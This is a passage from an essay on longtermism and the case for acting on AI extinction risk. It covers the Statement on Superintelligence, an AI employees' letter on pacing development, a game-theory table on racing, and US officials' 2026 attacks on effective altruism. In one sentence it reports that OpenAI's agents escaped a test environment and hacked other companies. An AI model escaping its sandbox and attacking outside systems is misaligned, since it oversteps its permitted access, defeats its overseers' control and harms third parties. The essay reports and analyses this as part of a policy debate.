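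The present-lives case also depends much more on forecasts. One commenter on Alexander's post, who teaches introductory courses on effective altruism, asks students to convert the risk into deaths per year. With eight billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in the next century means about 8 million expected deaths a year, many times the number from malaria. A 0.1 per cent chance means 80,000, which the commenter thinks would deserve less money than more likely dangers. A longtermist might give AI the same priority in both cases, because even 0.1 per cent of 10¹⁶ lives is 10¹³.

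Another commenter argued that people who think only about the present will want the risk to be low during their own lifetimes, while longtermists need it to stay low permanently. Thorstad's calculations show that the future has astronomical value only if humanity reaches lasting safety. Longtermists may therefore want slow work on institutions and international cooperation that would do little for anyone now alive.

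MacAskill preferred to promote longtermism mainly because he thought advocates should promote their goals, not just a means to them. If people eat less meat only for their health, for example, they may replace beef with chicken, which doesn't help advocates whose goal is to protect animals. He feared that people who joined the cause only because AI might kill them soon would drift away if progress in AI slowed down. Others might decide that the benefits of AI to people now alive were worth the risk, and try to speed up its development. Bostrom's 2026 paper shows how easily someone can reach that conclusion by considering only people now alive.

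But a broad appeal to the future has practical drawbacks too. One commenter worried that talk of 10³⁰ future people would make people who reject longtermism feel unwelcome in work on AI risk. MacAskill accepted that the best argument varies with the audience and suggested promoting both longtermism and the idea of existential risk. He cited message tests in which the two did about equally well, although another reader replied that two of the three best messages were really about risk.

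### Being open about one's reasons

Lifland told Alexander that appealing only to present lives felt "intellectually dishonest to some extent", because he was not convinced that those lives were enough to make existential risk a priority. Alexander had just written that his own longtermism rested on the intuition that extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Lifland answered that the appeal would be less dishonest if it included this reason, which Alexander's original post had left out.

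Advocates can lead with a reason that isn't their main one without misleading anyone. Someone who cares most about the far future can tell a senator that monitoring for new diseases will save her constituents' lives. If that is true and enough to justify the cost, the senator has a good reason to vote for the programme, whatever the advocate's motive. But the advocate misleads her if they let her believe that saving present lives justifies the cost when they privately think it doesn't.

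An advocate who would still want the money if the danger were two centuries away should tell the senator that they are also asking on behalf of future people. They should disclose any other aims that their allies would object to. For example, someone who campaigns against AI because it might kill everyone, but who would welcome happy machines gradually replacing humanity, is asking for help from people who may want to prevent that replacement.

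Lifland thought that honesty mattered most with people who might work on existential risk themselves. He was less sure about donors and even less about policymakers. It is not obvious why policymakers should come last, since they spend other people's money and make laws that bind everyone. His practical advice is more convincing. He suggests describing the dangers before using the word "longtermism", then explaining that many are near but that advocates care about them partly because humanity could have a long future.

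A campaigner can't fit a moral theory into a one-sentence statement, but can explain it honestly when asked. Ord's book has room for several reasons, and he tells readers which matter most to him, so they can accept his conclusion for their own reasons and still know his.

### Longtermism's reception after 2022

When MacAskill replied to Alexander, he thought the press had received his book fairly well. He reported that the hostility was mostly about Elon Musk's endorsement, effective altruism's links with billionaires and the standard objections to utilitarianism, more than about longtermism itself. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had paid for the FTX Future Fund, which MacAskill had advised and which was a large funder of longtermist projects. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

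The scandal damaged longtermism's reputation and cost its projects a lot of money. It was also a fair reason to ask how the movement chose its donors and how much influence they had. But a donor's crimes don't show that future people matter less, and they would count against longtermism itself only if its principles recommended them. Someone who judged every act purely by its expected benefits might approve of a fraud that was likely enough to succeed and would pay for enough good work. That is an objection to maximising expected benefits without limits, and it applies equally to stealing to buy mosquito nets for people alive today.

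A few months earlier, the journalist Matthew Yglesias had made a similar objection in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, arguing, like Alexander, that reducing existential risk is important without any ambitious philosophy. *More Longtermism* (2022) quotes his example, in which killing half of all people would reduce the chance that climate change causes extinction from 0.001 per cent to 0.0001 per cent. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, that reduction is worth 90 billion lives, far more than the four billion killed. Yglesias expected most people to find that conclusion odd. Longtermists who accept a rule against killing can also reject it, but they then have to admit that the size of the future does not determine which actions are permissible.

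The New Republic's reviewer criticised both longtermism's backers and its premises. The complaint about "the billionaire politics it seeks to impose on the rest of us" is about who funds the movement and who benefits from it. The reviewer also doubted that anyone can shape events thousands of years ahead, and found MacAskill's advice about which values to promote empty. These objections would be just as strong if the movement had no billionaire backers. However, the reviewer describes longtermism as the view that our highest duty is to increase the odds that humanity survives and settles other galaxies, which is much closer to strong longtermism than to the view MacAskill says he defends in the book.

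Philosophers have also questioned whether we should care as much about people in the far future as about people alive today. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, argues that doing so would make our own lives less authentic and less meaningful. He thinks this undermines at least the strongest kinds of longtermism, but that we should probably still do much more for the far future than we do now. Hupfer, in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, tries to balance concern for the future with the needs of people alive today, and objects that critics caricature longtermists as obsessed with AI takeovers and distant planets.

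Some of longtermism's opponents rejected concern for the future along with the movement. The *Article on polarisation against longtermism* criticises the left-wing journalist Nathan J. Robinson for indifference to human extinction, and warns others on the left against dismissing future generations out of dislike for some longtermists. It adds that people can care about future generations without accepting utilitarianism or the total view.

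Neither the 2023 statement nor Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim appeals to the far future, but the FTX scandal may not be the reason. Alexander had recommended that advocates stop talking about the far future seven months before FTX collapsed, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the collapse, which made dangerous AI seem much closer. Advocates who feared that AI would kill people now alive had good reason to begin with that danger, regardless of longtermism's reputation.

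## Who supports action on AI extinction risk, and on what grounds

The 2023 statement on AI and extinction did not commit its signatories to any particular policy. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

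A short introduction lists what people fear from superintelligence: humans might become economically obsolete, they might lose their freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, national security might suffer, and, last on the list, humans might go extinct. So someone who thought extinction very unlikely could still sign because of concerns about jobs or civil liberties.

### The signatories and their reasons

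The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The Future of Life Institute also counted among the signatories seven former members of Congress from both parties, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

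The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes many of the signatories on their reasons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that the developers themselves see a significant chance of extinction. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, feared for "the very foundations of our common humanity" and wanted AI to serve dignity and justice. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. Mark Beall, another signatory, warned of "power without moral restraint". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that groom children and make "zillions of dollars serving ads", an objection to what AI companies already do.

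Of the signatories quoted in the release, only Russell and Beall mention extinction by name, and none appeals to the number of people who might live in the future. Several say that people should control technology, or that machines should not replace humans. These reasons are closer to Frick's belief that humanity is valuable in itself, or to the attachments Scheffler describes, than to Bostrom's argument from the number of future people. But the institute chose which remarks to publish, and some signatories may have left out reasons they thought would persuade fewer people.

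The signatories also differ about what they are asking for. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Other signatories could reasonably have understood "prohibition" to mean a ban, especially since meeting the safety condition would not be enough to lift it.

It is unclear how many people have signed. The institute reported almost 65,000 signatures soon after the launch. The letter's page lists 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, gives more than 110,000. The totals may come from different dates.

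The institute released its own national poll with the letter. In the poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll doesn't show this, because that 95 per cent includes anyone who was undecided or would accept a race under some rules. The 64 per cent figure is better evidence, though the institute campaigns for the policy.

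In the following months the institute focused more on protecting people from AI in daily life. In February 2026 it began a multimillion-dollar campaign called Protect What's Human. In March it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to protect families from dangerous AI companion apps, and conservative and progressive groups together published a set of "pro-human" principles. Parents who worry about chatbots may join such a campaign without having any view about extinction. This makes the coalition larger, but makes it harder to tell how many members would support a costly measure whose only benefit was a lower risk of extinction.

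### The employees' letter

People who build AI made a more cautious request in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the incident shook even Sam Altman, who said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

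On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They did not ask for a pause now.

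Their main concern was the automation of AI research. They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to it, and that nobody can predict exactly how much it would speed up progress. The letter opens with the hope that AI could make the future dramatically better, so people who wanted to build superintelligence eventually could sign it. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. He wrote that it raised his hope "that we will manage to not die".

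The employees had good reason to address a government and not just their own managers. Suppose two companies each value humanity's survival at 100. Each company that races adds five percentage points to the risk of extinction, an expected loss of 5 for both companies. A company gains 8 by getting ahead and loses 8 by falling behind. The table shows the result for one company.

| This company | If its rival slows down | If its rival races |
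|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 0 | −13 |
| Races | 3 | −10 |

The company gets a better result by racing, whatever its rival does. But if both race, each ends up with −10, when each could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An enforceable rule that slowed both would leave both better off.

It would not be one if a company gained only 4 by getting ahead and lost only 4 by falling behind. Racing alone would then give it −1, which is worse than 0. If its rival raced, slowing down would give it −9, which is better than −10. Slowing down would be better whatever its rival did. So a company that thinks its own work adds a lot to the danger, and cares enough about survival, has a reason to slow down by itself. A company that thinks its rivals would soon build the same system anyway will think it adds much less to the danger, and may race for a small advantage.

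A third group asked for action that summer on economic grounds. In "We Must Act Now", published on 13 July, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates urged governments to prepare for a transformation that could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026) describes it as a warning about the economic consequences of advanced AI. This group might well favour some of the same policies as people who fear extinction, but a tax or retraining scheme could solve the economic problem without preventing an AI from killing people.

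### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers speak more moderately to the press but express fear in private.

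Sceptics often suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026), so he no longer stood to gain from a rise in its valuation. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the risk.

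Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly with Coxon but stayed at the company. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

The two men may have agreed about both the danger and the ethics. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent when a careful researcher stays and 10.001 per cent when they leave, staying saves an expected 80,000 living people. But if the researcher's work mainly helps the company build dangerous systems sooner, leaving is better. People who agree about the overall risk can easily disagree about the much smaller effect of one researcher staying.

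Two people who both fear that AI will kill everyone may also disagree on moral grounds about whether to stay at an AI company. Someone who thinks mainly about outcomes will stay if that lowers the risk. A contractualist may feel unable to take part in imposing such a risk on people who haven't agreed to it, even if the company would be slightly more dangerous without them.

### Religious grounds

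On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI. In his address, printed in the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he warned that AI needs to be "disarmed". He meant that people must free it from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He compared this with the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament and argued that any great technical power needs moral judgement and public control.

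Leo spoke of autonomous weapons that hardly anyone can govern, and of algorithms that use prejudiced data to deny people healthcare or work, but he did not mention extinction. He also told his listeners not to fear AI. His address therefore shouldn't be counted as support for a ban on superintelligence, although his AI adviser, Paolo Benanti, signed the October letter.

His reasons do bear on extinction. Leo said that every person is "unique and irreplaceable" and has a vocation to love and worship that no machine can replace. If so, killing people would be a grave wrong however many machines flourished afterwards, and a world of happy machines would still lack something very important. But the argument doesn't support the idea that twice as many people would be twice as good. Leo asked for respect for each person, including the poor and those who have no voice in decisions about AI.

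Evangelical Christians often begin with the first chapters of Genesis, where God makes human beings in his own image, gives them authority over other creatures and puts Adam in a garden to tend it. They believe that people have a special dignity because they are made in God's image, and that people are stewards who must look after what God has entrusted to them, as Adam was told to tend the garden. A steward who released a machine that nobody could control would neglect that duty. Walter Kim, another evangelical signatory of the October letter, asked for "clear and morally informed parameters" and wanted people to use AI to relieve suffering.

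Providence, the belief that God governs history, can make extinction seem impossible. In 2019, evangelical leaders convened by the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. They wrote that they do not fear the future, because nothing humans create can defeat God's plan of redemption or take humanity's place as the bearer of his image. Someone certain of this must put the probability that AI will permanently replace humanity at zero, and no AI researcher's estimate would change their mind.

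Such a person may still have strong reasons to prevent a catastrophe, because belief in divine protection takes away much of the case for preventing extinction in particular but very little of the case for preventing mass death. God's promise to Noah after the flood did not prevent plagues or world wars, and most people who trust in God still look before they cross a road. Someone who believes that God will always preserve at least a remnant of humanity can also think that AI might kill 99 per cent of people, and can support nearly any measure that would prevent this. They would only see no reason for extra measures to protect the last 1 per cent, such as a refuge for survivors.

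Leo's address suggests how a religious leader can discourage complacency without denying providence. He quoted Paul's instruction to the Thessalonians not to sleep "as others do" but to keep awake. Moore and Kim evidently didn't think their faith made caution unnecessary either. Their signatures aren't evidence that most evangelicals agree with them, and those who expect and welcome the end of the world may disagree.

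### The government's attack on effective altruism

In September 2026, senior US officials began to attack effective altruism by name. Several leaders of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had just called for slower development. The Defense Department answered on X with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

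In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) reports other statements from the same week. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, said that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the rules of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" would make the United States less competitive. Trump said that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

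The hostility was not entirely new. In an earlier dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called the company's terms "defective altruism". He also directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it, Common Dreams reported. That dispute was about who decides how the armed forces use AI, and had little to do with future generations.

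A memo that then circulated in the White House called effective altruism alarmist, globalist and cult-like, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), which cites Axios. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort by Trump's allies to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". The memo also accused the effective altruism movement of preferring "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for farmed animals.

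### What the critics argue

The administration mainly argues that slowing down would let China win. This is a serious objection to the United States slowing down alone. It is a weaker objection to the employees' letter, which asks for an international effort, though an agreement would do little good if China signed it and then secretly broke it. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) adds that officials feared a slowdown would damage a stock market that depends heavily on AI companies.

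Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence company Palantir, objected to concern about AI safety by comparing it with Marxism-Leninism. In both cases, he argued, a small group claims special knowledge of the future and concludes that it must restrain everyone else for their own good. Critics can raise a similar worry about any expert body, and it is a good reason to let voters decide. But the people who build superintelligence are also a small group acting on predictions about the future, and their decisions could kill people who never agreed to the risk. Sankar's objection therefore supports public control over both groups.

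Conservative writers also attack the movement's ethics. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* claims that effective altruists put "utility" above ordinary duties to family, God, country and truth. It objects that longtermism could let the welfare of "trillions of potential future beings" outweigh the needs and rights of people alive today. It also criticizes the philosopher Peter Singer for holding that newborn babies do not have the same claim to life as self-aware persons, and defends the equal dignity of every human being.

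These are real objections to strong longtermism and to some of Singer's views. Many effective altruists would reject parts of what Dossier attributes to them, and anyone who accepts a rule against killing already denies that future benefits can justify every harm. More importantly, the objections aren't reasons against preventing a disaster that would kill one's own family. A father who cares more about his children than about all future generations combined has a strong reason to want AI companies to be careful, if he thinks the danger is real.

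### The replies

Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the founders of effective altruism, wrote that he had first taken the Pentagon's slogan for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he stresses the movement's work on poverty. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that it has directed more than $2.6 billion to the organisations it recommends, and that this money will save over 340,000 lives. That is a good answer to anyone who calls the whole movement a doomsday cult, but it doesn't show that the movement's members are right about AI, since a person can choose excellent malaria charities and still make poor forecasts.

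Others replied that the movement is too varied to have one ideology. Participants at a conference in New York in October said that its members share some values but interpret them differently, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the charity platform Giving What We Can, thought it good that the movement had no leader, even if this meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, conceded that its ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", but saw the attention as an opportunity to explain them.

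The connections Sacks complains about exist. Donors linked to effective altruism have paid for AI safety work for years, and many effective altruists work at AI companies. Scribner notes that neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist, but AFP describes him as a key figure in the movement's early days who now distances himself from it. Even if effective altruists had paid for every warning about AI, the warnings could still be true, just as research paid for by an oil company can be accurate. Such funding is a reason to check the research more carefully. Many people outside the movement, including Hinton and Bengio, have also examined the danger and taken it seriously.

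### Whether longtermism lost support

Singer thinks the administration was angry about one part of the movement, its longtermist concern with catastrophes that could end our species. But he also describes OpenAI's escaped agents in July, then Coxon's resignation, then Amodei's essay asking for a slower pace, and then the attack. That sequence suggests a simpler explanation, that officials wanted AI to advance quickly and objected to the essay. They would have had a motive to attack Amodei even if he had never heard of longtermism.

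Longtermism still gave critics useful material, because concern for trillions of imaginary beings is easier to mock than concern for one's neighbours. A 2024 survey of effective altruists, cited by Forlini, found that about 70 per cent were left-leaning and 69 per cent were men, with an average age of 32. Those facts make it easy to present the movement as a faction, whatever moral theory its members hold.

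There is little evidence that the attack worked. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll from around that time, in which 63 per cent of Americans believed that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. She says hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. But one poll can't show a change, and the hacking incidents might have made people more worried with or without the campaign. The poll also measures belief in the danger, not willingness to support a law. Some people feared that the attacks would break up the agreement starting to form between the parties, and Republican support for regulation could have fallen while 63 per cent of all Americans still believed in the risk.

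An experiment could test whether effective altruism's reputation or the argument about future lives reduces support for regulating AI. Researchers could show people the same proposal and tell half of them that effective altruists support it. Within each half, some people would read only that AI might kill everyone now alive, and the others would also read that extinction would prevent trillions of future lives. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in support from 60 to 55 per cent, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each of the four groups, and more if they wanted to compare Republicans with Democrats.

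A second approach would be to interview the same people before and after a campaign like the one in September. If Republican support for AI rules fell from 70 to 60 per cent while Democratic support stayed the same, that would suggest the attack had succeeded. It would not show that longtermism was responsible, because officials had also talked about China, shrimp and families.

### Critics on the left

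Some on the left had objected to longtermism well before the Pentagon did. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a different letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two others, who had together written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that longtermism ignores the harm AI is already doing, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to be open about their systems and accountable for them. This is fairly direct evidence that the association with longtermism put off some people who might have supported strict regulation, although these critics also doubted the predictions about powerful AI.

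*The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in The New Republic, argues that the Silicon Valley elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Gyauch-Lewis thus accuses effective altruists of serving the AI industry's owners, whereas Sacks accuses them of obstructing the industry. There is some evidence for both accusations, since members of the movement have funded AI companies and also campaigned to regulate them.

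The complaint that extinction risk distracts from present harms is partly about the policies advocates ask for. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that headlines about extinction make the public care less about present harms, but a government might still adopt a rule that covers only superintelligence. Gebru and her co-authors would gain nothing from such a rule. Both they and people who fear extinction could support a rule that made companies disclose how they train their systems and report accidents.

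### A ban or a slower pace

The October letter and the employees' letter appeal to many of the same fears but call for different things. Some proposals would require less than either letter. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would bar developers from deploying the most advanced AI systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

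People with the same values can prefer different measures because they make different political predictions. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent, an international ban would reduce it to 2 per cent, and tools for pacing development would reduce it to 14 per cent. If campaigners have a 10 per cent chance of winning the ban and a 60 per cent chance of winning the tools, campaigning for the ban lowers the risk by an expected 1.8 percentage points and campaigning for the tools lowers it by 3.6. If the chance of winning the ban is 30 per cent instead, campaigning for the ban is better, because it lowers the risk by an expected 5.4 points.

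The letter's second condition raises a moral question that better forecasts wouldn't settle. The signatories have said that the prohibition should continue even if scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, as long as most of the public still doesn't want it. That makes sense if people have a right to decide together about a change this large, as Häggström's argument for collective consent suggests. But about 62 million people die every year. Someone who thinks a safe superintelligence would prevent most of those deaths will find it hard to accept even a one-year delay, and a total utilitarian may also regret the happy lives that the delay prevents.

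### AI welfare and spending

Allies may also disagree about how much an AI's interests matter. Many of the October signatories say that AI should serve humanity, and the evangelical statement of 2019 denies that AI could ever have the same worth as a human. A utilitarian who is equally afraid of extinction may think that a sentient AI's suffering counts as much as a person's. The letter demands that superintelligence be controllable. The evangelical would see this control as good stewardship, but the utilitarian would have to ask whether controlling a sentient being for its whole existence would wrong it.

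Campaigners who call themselves pro-human might agree with their allies that AI has a 20 per cent chance of being sentient and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, but still disagree about how much an AI's welfare matters, for the same kind of reason that critics object to "shrimp over families". Hendrycks fears that some utilitarians would let AI replace us for the AI's benefit, and the campaigners will want to know whether their allies would. For now the two groups can work together, because neither wants a superintelligence that nobody understands.

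Funding decisions depend on both values and predictions. Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. By GiveWell's figures, its recommended charities save a life for roughly $7,600, so the same money could have saved about 3,900 people. For a donor who counted only people now alive, the OpenAI grant was the better choice if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about one in two million. If the donor also counted 10¹⁶ future lives, a reduction of less than one in a trillion would be enough.

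But both donors would have been mistaken if the grant mostly helped OpenAI build dangerous systems sooner, because it would then have raised the risk. Counting future lives would make that mistake look far worse.
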